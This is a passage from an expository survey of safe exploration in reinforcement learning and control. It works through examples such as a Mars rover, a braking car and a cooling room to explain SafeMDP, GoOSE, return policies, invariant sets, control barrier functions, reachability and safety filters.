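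A reinforcement learning agent can seldom choose the state for its next trial, because it has to act in whatever state its last action produced. It can still use the linear programme by fixing x at the current state, which gives exactly the actions that pass the one-step check. But success is no longer guaranteed, because the agent may be unable to reach the informative states. Each trial must also leave the system in a state from which the agent can safely continue, whereas the learner in the theorem starts again after each trial.

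### What the data are worth

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a system with four state variables. Each variable had to stay between −1 and 1, and each of the 16 coefficients could be anything from −4 to 4. The cost of a trial was minus the sum of the first two variables, and a lower total cost is better.

| Learner | Total cost of four trials |
|---|---|
| Fixes all trials in advance | −1.0000 |
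| Uses data as they arrive | −1.6385 |
| Lower bound, with the matrix known from the start | −2.2264 |

Before any trial, the worst matrix multiplies every variable by 4 with the most harmful sign, so the absolute values of the four variables can add up to at most 0.25. The lowest cost for a start is −0.25, and four such starts give the first total, −1. The learner that uses its data has the same cost on its first trial, but its other three trials have an average cost of −0.46.

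No learner could reach the lower bound, because its first trial cannot cost less than −0.25. Allowing for this raises the bound to about −1.92, which is closer to the algorithm's result. But the example favoured the algorithm. The 2023 paper repeated the test on 100 random systems with random costs and found average totals of −0.77 for trials fixed in advance, −1.22 for the algorithm and −3.18 for the lower bound. Using data closed about half the gap between fixed trials and the bound in the original example, but less than a fifth of the average gap across the random systems.

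One possible reason is that the algorithm greedily picks the next trial with the lowest cost, without considering how much that trial would reduce the cost of later ones. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open how far its total cost can be from the lowest achievable.

### Longer trials

A trial can also run for several steps if the system would stay inside S throughout under every remaining matrix. Longer trials provide more data per start, but they cannot make safe learning possible when one-step safe learning is impossible.

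If learning is possible with longer trials, it is also possible with one-step trials. Suppose a learner succeeds with two-step trials, one of which goes from x to x′ and then to x″. The learner could instead run a one-step trial from x and then another from x′. The first is safe because the two-step trial was. After it, every matrix still consistent with the data sends x to x′. The two-step trial was safe under all of these matrices, so each must send x′ to a state in S. The second trial therefore also passes the one-step check, and together the two give the same data as the two-step trial. The same argument works for any number of steps.

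The reverse is not true, because fewer starting states are safe for longer trials. In the four-variable example, the variables' absolute values could add up to at most 1/4 before the first one-step trial. For a two-step trial, the limit would be 1/64. For a trial of unlimited length, only the zero state would be safe, because one of the possible matrices multiplies every variable by 4 at each step.

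Longer trials, when possible, can have a lower cost. Ahmadi and colleagues compared trials of different lengths on a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The learner already knew the system's matrix to within a distance of 0.1. The state had to stay in a triangle, and the cost of starting a trial at a given state was 3 − x₁.

| Length of trial | Trials needed | Total cost | Average total over 100 random systems |
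|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 3.1489 | 3.5324 |
| Two steps | 1 | 1.9252 | 1.9484 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.0080 | 2.0246 |

One-step learning had the highest total cost because it needed two starts. Each start had a lower cost than those of the longer trials, about 1.57, because a one-step trial can begin closer to the edge of the triangle. A single two-step trial supplied both transitions needed to identify the matrix. A single unlimited trial did too, but it had to begin further inside the triangle.

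The size of the difference depends on the fixed charge of 3 per start. With a charge of 2, the lowest at which no start in the triangle has a negative cost, the totals would be about 1.15, 0.93 and 1.01. Two-step learning would still have the lowest total, but only narrowly. One-step trials make most sense when restarting adds little to the total or when the learner knows too little to predict further ahead.

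Almost all linear systems with n state variables need only n/2 two-step trials, or a single trial of n steps. One exception is a system whose state never changes, because the second step repeats the first. Safe starts are also harder to compute for longer trials. Ahmadi and colleagues describe them exactly for two steps when the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, but they do not expect an exact and efficient method for three or more. For trials of unlimited length, they compute a smaller set of starts that are certain to be safe.

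The method also allows for systems that are only partly linear. If the learner knows a limit on the nonlinear part of each next state, it can add that limit to the worst case. In a simulation with four variables and a nonlinear part of at most 0.1, the set of safe starting states grew over 30 trials until it nearly matched the set for a learner that knew the linear part exactly.

### SafeMDP and the Mars rover

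With a linear model, one trial can determine whether distant states are safe, as the trial at (1, 1) did for (2, 1). When the learner can assume only that nearby states are similar, it has to extend its safe region gradually from the edge. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presented an algorithm for this called SafeMDP. Its agent knows exactly where each action leads but does not know which states are safe. Each state has a number, called the safety feature, that must stay above a threshold. The agent can take noisy measurements of this number in the states it visits.

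Suppose a rover needs a radio signal of at least 3 units, and the signal changes by no more than 0.5 units per metre. If measurements show that the signal at one spot is between 5 and 6, every place within 4 metres must have enough signal. In symbols, a state s counts as safe if there is some state s′ in the known safe region for which

l(s′) − L·distance(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lowest value the data allow at s′, L is the Lipschitz constant and h is the threshold. SafeMDP gets these lower limits from a Gaussian process. Before visiting a state, it also requires a safe route there and a safe route back.

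If the signal at that spot turned out to be 6, places up to 6 metres away would count as safe, so measuring there again could enlarge the safe region. Turchetta and colleagues call such states expanders. SafeMDP picks the expander with the most uncertain value. The agent travels there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the safe region. It stops when its estimates of the values at all expanders are accurate enough.

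If the assumptions about smoothness and noise hold, then with a chosen probability the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores everything the safety checks allow it to reach after a finite number of measurements. It never reaches a safe area surrounded by unsafe ground. It may also stop in a corridor where the signal is 3.4 throughout. The whole corridor is safe, but a value of 3.4 guarantees only 2.9 one metre further on, so measurements inside it can't extend the safe region.

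Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The simulated rover moved one metre at a time and could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees for safety. It started on fairly flat ground between a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. They ran each method for 525 iterations or until the rover attempted an unsafe move.

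| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| Without the focus on expanders | Safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without requiring a way back | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

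The rover without a return requirement obeyed the slope limit at every step but still got stuck. The rover without the slope limit planned a way back, but it used a map that treated every slope as climbable.

Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than their theorem requires. They also had to tune how smooth they assumed the terrain to be so that the rover stayed safe and still made reasonable progress. They tested only one rover on one map, so their results show that the less cautious settings can work but not how often they fail.

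The assumption that the agent knows where every action leads is also strong. A rover's wheels can slip, for example. More recent research covers less predictable systems. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), for instance, deals with controlled systems whose behaviour is partly random.

### Checking only what the task needs

SafeMDP explores the whole safe region, even if the rover only has to reach one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addressed this with GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), an add-on to an existing algorithm that pursues the task but ignores safety. That algorithm proposes a state, and GoOSE finds out whether it is safe to visit.

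GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe to visit and return from even if the safety feature is as low as the data allow. The optimistic set contains those that might be safe if the feature is as high as the data allow. The existing algorithm can propose any state in the optimistic set. If the proposed state is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent takes measurements in safe states that could help determine whether the proposed state is safe, until that state either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the existing algorithm has to propose another.

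In the radio example, suppose the target is 5.5 metres from the spot where the signal is between 5 and 6. The signal at the target must then be at least 2.25, which is not enough. If the signal at the spot were 6, the signal at the target would be at least 3.25, which is enough, so measuring the spot again is worthwhile. SafeMDP might instead have measured a more uncertain spot on the far side of the region. GoOSE gives priority to states that seem to lie on a short path to the target.

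GoOSE also uses each measurement more fully than SafeMDP does. When the known value of each state in a row guarantees that the next is safe, SafeMDP adds one state to its safe set per iteration, while GoOSE adds the whole row at once.

GoOSE's safety guarantee is much the same as SafeMDP's and holds for any priority rule. In the worst case, GoOSE may need as many measurements as exploring everything would, so any reduction depends on the task. In 800 artificial worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a safe path to a target.

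Turchetta and colleagues then simulated 64 rover journeys at 16 sites on Mars, on maps between 1 and 1.5 kilometres wide. They included SEO, a 2018 algorithm that searches for a near-optimal policy while staying safe. The table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's.

| Measure | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
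| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

As with SafeMDP, the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. They also helped the rover by first adjusting the Gaussian process to each site, using 1,000 noisy measurements from random places, of the kind a satellite might supply.

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements to find a path, but its exploration required about 18 times as much travel as SEO's. Driving uses a real rover's time and energy, so SEO might be the better choice even though it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues point out that GoOSE could reduce its travel by giving lower priority to states far from the rover's current position.

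## How a safe next step can make failure unavoidable

A state can meet the safety specification now and still leave the agent no way to keep meeting it. A one-step check can let the agent enter such a state even when the controller knows the dynamics exactly and there are no disturbances, so better data would not solve this problem. SafeMDP therefore requires a safe route back from every state its agent visits.

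### Two failures with a perfect model

Lu and colleagues give an example with two state variables, x and y, and a control u:

next x = x/2 + y

next y = u.

The safety specification is that x must not exceed 1. The system starts at x = 1/2 and y = 0, and the controller chooses u = 1. This leads to x = 1/4 and y = 1, which is well within the limit. In the following step, x will be 1/8 + 1 = 9/8, whatever the controller does.

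The one-step check doesn't help in choosing u, because the next value of x is 1/4 for every u. It would permit even u = 1,000. Predicting two steps ahead would have shown that x would be 1/8 + u, so u had to be 7/8 or less. The specification has to hold at every step, so the system's stability doesn't excuse the violation. If the controller sets u to 0 after its mistake, x returns to 9/16 one step after the violation.

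The same thing can happen to a car with position p and speed v. In each step, the driver chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1:

next p = p + v

next v = v + u.

There is a wall just beyond position 10, so the specification is that p must be at most 10. The car is at position 4 with speed 2. Accelerating passes the check, because the next position is 6. From there the next position is 9 whatever the driver does, and the one after that is at least 11. If the driver coasts for the first step instead, there is still room to stop:

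| Step | Accelerate, then brake | Coast, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | position 4, speed 2 | position 4, speed 2 |
| 1 | position 6, speed 3 | position 6, speed 2 |
| 2 | position 9, speed 2 | position 8, speed 1 |
| 3 | position 11, speed 1 | position 9, speed 0 |

The check detects the danger too late. At position 6 and speed 3, it allows every action, including accelerating again. It doesn't reject any action until position 9, two steps after the mistake, where it rejects all of them.

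### Relative degree

In both examples, the action affects the limited quantity only after a delay. Control engineers call this delay the relative degree. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) defines it for continuous time as the number of times one must differentiate the limited quantity before the action appears in the formula. When time runs in steps, it is the number of steps an action takes to affect that quantity. The temperature of the cooling room has relative degree 1, because the cooling level changes the next reading. The car's position has relative degree 2, because acceleration changes the next speed, which changes the position one step later.

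If the relative degree is 2 or more, all actions lead to the same next value of the constrained quantity, so either all of them pass a one-step check against the constraint set or none does.

A relative degree of 1 doesn't guarantee safety either, because the action may take effect immediately but be too weak. If the cooling were as weak as the first cooling example allowed, even running it at full power might not hold a room at exactly 30 degrees.

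### Inertia, dead ends and accumulated harm

The car fails because its inertia carries it forward for several steps after the driver starts to brake. Bouvier and colleagues use the term "generalized inertia" for the rates of change in other systems that, like the car's speed, the control cannot alter immediately.

A dead end is different because nothing has to be moving. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers, who avoid valleys with no lift back up. A rover at the bottom of a crater may be on level ground and within its slope limit. Failure becomes unavoidable only if the rover has to get out, for example to recharge.

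Harm can also accumulate through steps that are each acceptable. Suppose a rover leaves its charger with 20 units of charge and must never run flat. It uses 1 unit a minute, whether or not it moves, and travels 1 metre a minute. After 9 metres it has 11 units left and can get back with 2 to spare. After 10 metres it has 10 left and would run flat on reaching the charger. A check of only the next minute's charge would keep allowing outward moves until the rover was 19 metres away.

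Risk accumulates in the same way. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, one action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a state with no exit. A check that allows a 10 per cent risk per step would permit this action every time, but the agent's chance of having avoided that state is 35 per cent after ten uses and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. They conclude that a list of safe states and actions cannot define safety, since a safe policy and an unsafe one may use the same actions and differ only in how often they take them. One remedy is to include the risk taken so far in the state, much as MASE tracks its remaining allowance.

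### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel address this by requiring that the agent be able to return. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ after a recall. The recall comes at a random time, with the same small probability at every step.

The agent needs a return policy that works even though it doesn't know which of the possible models is true. Suppose the way home is on the left in one model and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way back exists in both models, but an agent that can't tell which one is true should not set out.

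An agent can also get stuck even if there is a way back in the average model. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be firm, in which case the agent can always climb it, or loose, in which case it never can. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying seems certain to get up eventually. Its real chance is only 50 per cent, because if the ground is loose, every attempt fails.

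The random recall makes δ-safety depend on how long the agent expects to operate before it is recalled. If the chance of a recall is 1 per cent per step and the chance of getting stuck is 0.1 per cent per step, the agent is still free at the recall about 91 per cent of the time. Its policy would count as 90 per cent safe, although without a recall the agent would certainly get stuck eventually.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move succeeds with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is zero for a certain move and largest at even odds. The algorithm first finds the best policy for returning, then the best exploration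 policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above δ. The penalty can make the algorithm more cautious than necessary. In one of their examples, it treats a real 20 per cent risk of losing the way back as 40 per cent.

They tested this in grid worlds where every square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, so it can easily jump into a pit it can't climb out of. On entering a square, it sees the heights of the squares around it. Explorers without a safety constraint, including R-max, often got stuck before they had seen the whole map. The safe explorer avoided moves with no known way back and took some of them later, when it had seen enough of the map to find a return route.

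Moldovan and Abbeel then generated random worlds from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 squares, with 1,000 runs at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of the world that the agent uncovered, because an agent stuck in a pit can't explore any further.

The result was similar on a terrain model of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45. The table shows how much it reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of uncertainty, in 15,000 steps:

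| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it did no better than one required to have a 98 per cent chance of returning under the average model. Guaranteeing a return was impossible on this terrain. Requiring only a 70 per cent chance gave by far the most information, but few operators would accept a 30 per cent chance of losing a real rover. These figures come from a single area, so the exact ratios mean little.

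An agent still needs a safety specification when it has a way back. Turchetta and colleagues found that their rover needed both. Requiring an agent to return home can also be stricter than necessary for safety. For example, a rover that can reach a second charger does not need to go back to the first.

### How far ahead is far enough

Predicting several steps ahead reveals the car's mistake. Accelerating from position 4 passes a two-step check because positions 6 and 9 both meet the specification, but it fails a three-step check because the third position is at least 11. The number of steps needed depends on how long a system can keep meeting its specification after a violation has become unavoidable.

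Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, formalize this by assuming that there is a number H* such that any irrecoverable state, one from which a violation can no longer be avoided, leads to a violation within H* steps. Under this assumption, an agent with a perfect model never has to look more than H* steps past its next state.

For a car that never exceeds speed 3, H* is 3, because the car can stop in three steps and any collision with the wall will happen by then. For the rover with 20 units of charge, H* is 10, and with 2,000 units it would be 1,000. A rover in a crater might survive for years. The assumption therefore suits failures caused by inertia much better than those caused by dead ends or slowly accumulating harm.

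Thomas and colleagues use H* to set a penalty instead of building a filter. In their theory, a violation traps the agent for ever in a state where it loses C points at every step. If normal rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, the penalty must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

An agent that enters an irrecoverable state earns at most r_max per step for H* steps before the losses begin. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever. The formula makes staying safe better even in this least favourable comparison. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100 and 151 when it is 500.

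This penalty avoids a weakness of ordinary penalties because the agent can encounter violations in a learned model before it encounters them in reality. The engineer must specify which states are violations, but not which are irrecoverable. To allow for model error, the theory assumes the worst of a set of predicted next states at every step. The agent's choice is safe if the set always contains the true next state and some action has a worst-case value at least as high as earning r_min forever. Far from the data, the set may be so large that no action has a high enough worst-case value.

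The tested algorithm, SMBPO, departs from this theory. It uses an ensemble of neural networks and averages over their predictions, because taking the worst one seemed too cautious and hindered exploration. It predicts 10 steps ahead, which worked slightly better than 5. In the tests, three simulated robots had to move forward without falling over, and a fourth had to do so without touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per robot, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or better than those of four safety methods that learned no model, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as fast but committed more violations. SMBPO still committed some violations, which is unsurprising because it begins with random actions.

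Looking further ahead does not always help, because errors in each predicted step carry into the next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) avoids step-by-step prediction by training a network to estimate directly whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next H control steps. A filter then adjusts each action to keep this estimate from falling too quickly. The robot trained on flat ground in simulation and was then tested on uneven ground and with harder pushes.

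A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the network was harder to train and became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered rewards and sometimes made falls more common. SPICE showed the same pattern. The best horizon therefore balances the time a failure takes to develop against how far ahead the predictions remain useful.

A controller can also check that a backup policy would bring the system to a state from which it can stay safe. *SAFTER* (2026) notes that this gives warnings that a check of the current state cannot, but makes the optimisation problem at each step much larger. In a random system, it may be impossible to guarantee recovery, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts states from which recovery is highly probable.

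### Balls of actions that are safe for a whole trajectory

Lu and colleagues want the agent to explore freely for T steps without repeating the check at each one. They look for a region of actions such that any sequence of T actions drawn from it keeps the expected state within the limits at every step, under every model in the confidence ball. The region is also a ball, centred on an action already known to be safe, such as the nominal safe action.

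In the two-variable example, holding u constant eventually brings x to 2u, so the largest ball around u = 0 that is safe for any number of steps has a radius of 1/2. A single action of 7/8 would also be safe if the controller followed it with 0, but the ball excludes it because the agent chooses from the ball without further checks and might choose 7/8 every time.

An exact formula can check one step, but finding the ball is harder because the unknown coefficients multiply one another over several steps. Lu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the worst case, but it is so loose that they use a search instead. The search starts with a random model and random actions, then adjusts each in turn to push the limited variable as high as possible. If the variable exceeds its limit at any step, the ball is too large. The algorithm doubles the radius until a ball fails this test, then narrows down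 the largest radius that passes.

The search can miss the true worst case by settling on a model and actions that are only locally the worst. Finding a violation therefore shows that the ball is unsafe, but the ball may still be unsafe if the search finds none. Restarting from several random points makes a miss less likely, but the method still lacks the guarantee of the one-step formula.

The researchers tested it on their simulated data-centre cooling system, which had one fancoil, a unit that blows air through water-cooled coils. Only one variable had a limit. Trajectories lasted 20 steps, or 10 minutes.

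In the first experiment, the estimated model was exactly right, but the algorithm had to allow for errors of different sizes. As the allowed error grew from zero, the radius of the safe ball fell quickly, then more slowly, reaching about 0.24 when the allowed error was 2.15 per cent of the overall size of the model's coefficients. Above that, only the nominal safe action remained, so the agent could do nothing but repeat it.

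The second experiment compared exploring in one ball with exploring in up to 14. After every 100 trajectories, the controller updated its model and the balls. In the version with several balls, it also picked two actions on the edge of an existing ball and looked for a new safe ball around each, keeping those with a radius above 0.2. These were the results after 20,000 transitions:

| Exploration | Error bound at 95% confidence | Actual error |
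|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

Several balls gave more varied data, so the actual error was 40 per cent lower. The advantage shrank as data accumulated. The bound determines the size of the balls, and in both versions it was at least four times the actual error, so the agent had much less freedom than it could safely have used.

Collecting 20,000 transitions would take almost seven days on one fancoil. Lu and colleagues point out that a data centre has many fancoils that could explore at the same time, and that a controller rarely needs an accurate model of conditions it will never meet. They report how fast the model improved and the balls grew, but not how often the temperature passed its limit, so the experiment is better evidence of the method's learning efficiency than of its safety.

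### When one step is enough

A one-step check can protect a system indefinitely if every state within the limit has an action that is certain to keep the next state within it. The cooling room narrowly failed this test before the first trial, which showed that each unit of cooling removes at least 0.855 degrees, so full cooling removes at least 3.42 degrees. The controller could then bring even a room at 30 degrees down to 28.68 or lower in one step, so it would always have a permitted action.

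A buffer can make up for a short delay. If the cooling takes effect one step late, the room can warm by at most 2.1 degrees in the meantime. The controller can therefore keep the room from passing 30 degrees by switching to full cooling whenever the next temperature might exceed 27.9.

A buffer works for room temperature because the room can warm by only a limited amount in one step. A faster car travels farther in each step and also takes longer to stop. At a top speed of 3, it needs a buffer of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 in front of the wall, and at a top speed of 6 it needs 21, more than three times as much. Dalal and colleagues' case for one-step checks is convincing for temperatures that respond quickly, but for moving vehicles it depends on low speeds or generous buffers, which their experiments had.

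A comparison in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fits this view. They tested a filter with a limited horizon on several simulated systems while adding noise to the commands it had to correct. At the highest noise level, a system that moved exactly like the car and a pole balanced on a cart both reached states where the filter could find no acceptable sequence of actions. In a system of four water tanks, where each level responds to a control in the next step, the filter prevented every violation at every noise level. Without the filter, the levels broke their limits in up to 49 per cent of steps. The tanks also had much more room between their limits, so the quick response may not be the only reason the filter succeeded there.

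Where a fixed buffer would waste too much space, the controller can make it depend on speed. Bouvier and colleagues do this for a pole on a cart that must not lean more than 0.2 radians. Their buffer begins at 0.1 radians, where the pole may rotate towards the limit at up to 1 radian per second. The permitted speed then falls in a straight line to zero at 0.2 radians:

speed ≤ 2 − 10 × angle.

They train a policy to slow the pole enough to stay within this line throughout the buffer. The policy is a linear function of the state there, so they only need to test it at the buffer's corners, with a margin for how far the dynamics are from linear. In simulation, no pole that entered the buffer below the speed limit went past 0.2 radians under this policy, but some did under an ordinary one.

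The guarantee applies to the trained policy in a system without random disturbances, and Bouvier and colleagues leave safety during training to future work. But the new limit is useful for a one-step check because it combines angle and speed, so pushing the cart affects it immediately. Its relative degree is 1 instead of 2.

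## Choosing the set of safe states so that one step is enough

The speed limit that Bouvier and colleagues placed on the falling pole follows a general pattern. The controller checks whether the next state lies in an invariant set, rather than only whether that state meets the safety specification. A set is invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside the set. If the invariant set lies within the constraint set, checking one step at a time is enough to keep the specification satisfied forever. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call invariance the central notion underlying safety in this sense.

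### Proof by induction

Let S be the constraint set, U the uncertainty set and I a set of states with two properties:

1. Every state in I is also in S.
2. For every state s in I there is an action a such that f(s, a) lies in I for every model f in U.

The one-step check now permits an action only if its next state lies in I under every model in U. Suppose the system starts in I and U contains the true model. If the state at step t is in I, the second property ensures that at least one action passes the check. The agent takes such an action, and the state at step t + 1 is also in I because the true model is one of those checked. By induction, every state the system visits is in I, and therefore meets the specification because I lies inside S.

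The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the agent can try them at random. The proof also still holds as the agent learns about the dynamics. When new data remove models from U, an action that worked for every model in U still works for those that remain, so I remains invariant. Recomputing I may make it larger, but safety doesn't require this.

### One action for all models

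The second property requires a single action that works for every model, because the agent can't tell which model is true. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, the way home was on the left in one model and on the right in the other, so each model had a safe turn, but neither turn was safe in both.

Before the first trial, the cooling room has no invariant set, because the temperature could rise by 0.1 degrees in every step even under full cooling. It could therefore eventually pass 30 degrees from any starting temperature. After the first trial, the whole constraint set is invariant.

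A controller that required an invariant set from the beginning would never have run that trial. The definition treats the uncertainty set as fixed and doesn't account for what the next few observations would reveal, so it is safe but sometimes far too strict.

### The car's stopping set

For the car that hit the wall, simple addition gives the invariant set. The car must not pass position 10, and in each step it moves by its current speed before its speed changes by at most 1. If it brakes from a whole-number speed v, it travels v, then v − 1, and so on down to 1, which adds up to v(v + 1)/2. A car at position p therefore stops at p + v(v + 1)/2, and the set is

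p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 10.

Every state in the set has p ≤ 10, so it lies inside the constraint set. Braking preserves it. One step of braking takes the car to position p + v and speed v − 1, and its new stopping position is

p + v + (v − 1)v/2 = p + v(v + 1)/2,

the same as before. A car at speed 0 can simply stay where it is. This is also the largest possible invariant set, because no action stops the car sooner than full braking.

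Coasting moves the stopping position forward by v, and accelerating moves it forward by 2v + 1. From position 4 and speed 2, where the car would stop at 7, the check gives these results:

| Action | Next state | Stopping position | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | position 6, speed 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Coast | position 6, speed 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Accelerate | position 6, speed 3 | 12 | No |

All three actions lead to position 6, so a check against the constraint set would give the same result for all three. While the car can still stop, the new check rejects the acceleration that made the crash unavoidable.

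### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes an invariant set with a single number h(s), which is nonnegative inside the set and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(state)

under every model in the uncertainty set, where α is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. If h is nonnegative now, the right-hand side is nonnegative too, so the next state is also in the set. A function qualifies as a barrier only if every state in the set has an action that meets this condition.

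For the car, h can be the distance from its stopping position to the wall, 10 − p − v(v + 1)/2. At position 4 and speed 2, h is 3. It would stay at 3 after braking, fall to 1 after coasting and fall to −2 after accelerating. With α = 1, the next value of h only has to be nonnegative, so braking and coasting both pass. With α = 0.5, it has to be at least 1.5, so only braking passes. A smaller α makes the car slow down earlier, which adds nothing to the proof if the models are right but leaves some room for error if they are wrong.

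The filter usually looks for the action nearest to the agent's proposal that meets the condition. According to Schoellig and colleagues, this problem is convex, and so easy to solve reliably, when the dynamics are linear and h is concave. Otherwise it may be a small nonconvex problem. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall. For many robots this condition is linear in the action, so the problem is a quadratic programme with one safety condition.

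Finding h is harder. Engineers often build it by hand from distances and speeds, and the result usually covers only part of the largest invariant set. It can also fail altogether if they assume stronger brakes or sharper steering than the machine has.

### Reachability value functions

Reachability analysis computes the largest invariant set from a model instead of relying on a good guess. It gives each state a value, the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances act as badly as possible. If c(s) is the present margin, such as the distance to the wall, the computation starts with V₀(s) = c(s) and repeats

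Vₖ₊₁(s) = the smaller of c(s) and maxₐ min_f Vₖ(f(s, a)).

The maximum over actions is outside the minimum over models, so one action must work for all models. For the car at position 6 and speed 3, successive rounds give 4, 1, −1 and −2, after which the value stops changing. The final value is negative, so the state is outside the set. The car's barrier function h is the same as its value function, and both equal −2 here because the best the car can do is stop 2 units past the limit.

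*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the standard solver, which stores a value at every point of a grid over the state space. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about five or six variables. Derajić's grid for a robot with three variables had 300,000 points, and a coarser grid for a robot with four had 2.56 million. Solving all the training maps on a graphics processor took about 1.2 hours for the first robot and 16.3 hours for the second, even though the second had fewer maps. A stored solution is fast to use, but it is valid only for the obstacles in the map it was computed for.

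### Shields from a logical specification

If a system has a finite number of states, a program can find the largest invariant set by elimination. It starts with all states that meet the specification and deletes each one in which every action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until a round deletes nothing. A table of the actions permitted in the remaining states is called a shield. If the car's position is a whole number from 0 to 10 and its speed a whole number from 0 to 4, there are 55 combinations. The program deletes 10, 6, 3 and 1 of them in four rounds, leaving 35. It deletes the state at position 6 and speed 3 in the second round.

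Shields are especially useful for requirements about sequences of events. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Suppose the cooling room's compressor must stay off for at least three steps whenever it stops. No set of temperatures can express this rule, so the program adds a counter to the state, with one value for "running" and three for how long the compressor has been off. This makes the table up to four times as large.

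The counter changes which states are safe. The room can warm by 6.3 degrees in three steps without cooling, so the compressor may stop only at 23.7 degrees or below. Checking only the next temperature would allow it to stop at 27.9 degrees.

Looking up an action in the table takes almost no time, but the table, much like a reachability grid, becomes impractical to build as the numbers of variables and rules grow. For a continuous system, the designer must divide the state space into cells and assume that an action taken in a cell could have any result possible from any point in that cell. Smaller cells make the shield less cautious but the table bigger.

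### Backup trajectories

A controller can also search for a safe sequence of actions at every step instead of computing a large invariant set. It permits an action if, from the next state, it can find a sequence of actions that meets the specification throughout and ends in a small, known invariant set. For the car, that set can be all states in which the car is stopped at position 10 or less. If the car coasts from position 4, it can then brake through position 8 and stop at 9. If it accelerates instead, braking takes it through position 9 to 11, so the controller does not permit accelerating.

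The proof uses the plan found in the previous step. If the controller finds no backup for the new proposal, it takes the next action of the old plan and extends that plan by one step inside the small invariant set, so it always has a valid plan, provided it found one at the start and its model is correct. When the model is uncertain, the same plan must work for every possible model, which designers usually ensure by adding margins that grow along the trajectory.

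A predictive safety filter solves an optimisation problem over the whole sequence to find the permitted action nearest to the agent's proposal. This is a quadratic programme if the dynamics and limits are linear, and a harder nonconvex problem otherwise. Model predictive shielding simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking. This takes less computation, but it rejects an action whenever that policy fails, even if another would have worked. A short horizon also makes both methods more restrictive. With two braking steps, the car's filter rejects any action that leads to a speed above 2, even on an empty road.

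*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, April 2026) looks for backups by random sampling. The filter draws N sequences of actions and accepts the proposal if at least one sequence is safe and ends in the invariant set. Because the filter keeps an exact backup from an earlier step, unlucky samples can cause a needless intervention but not a collision. The proof assumes known dynamics without random disturbances and requires the filter to accept the first proposal.

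Their main result limits needless interventions. If

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1),

then whenever the filter intervenes, it can be at least 1 − β confident that no more than a fraction ε of the sequences it might have drawn were safe. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757. A direct calculation gives an even smaller number. If more than a tenth of the sequences were safe, the chance of drawing none in N attempts would be below 0.9^N, which falls under 10⁻¹⁶ at N = 350.

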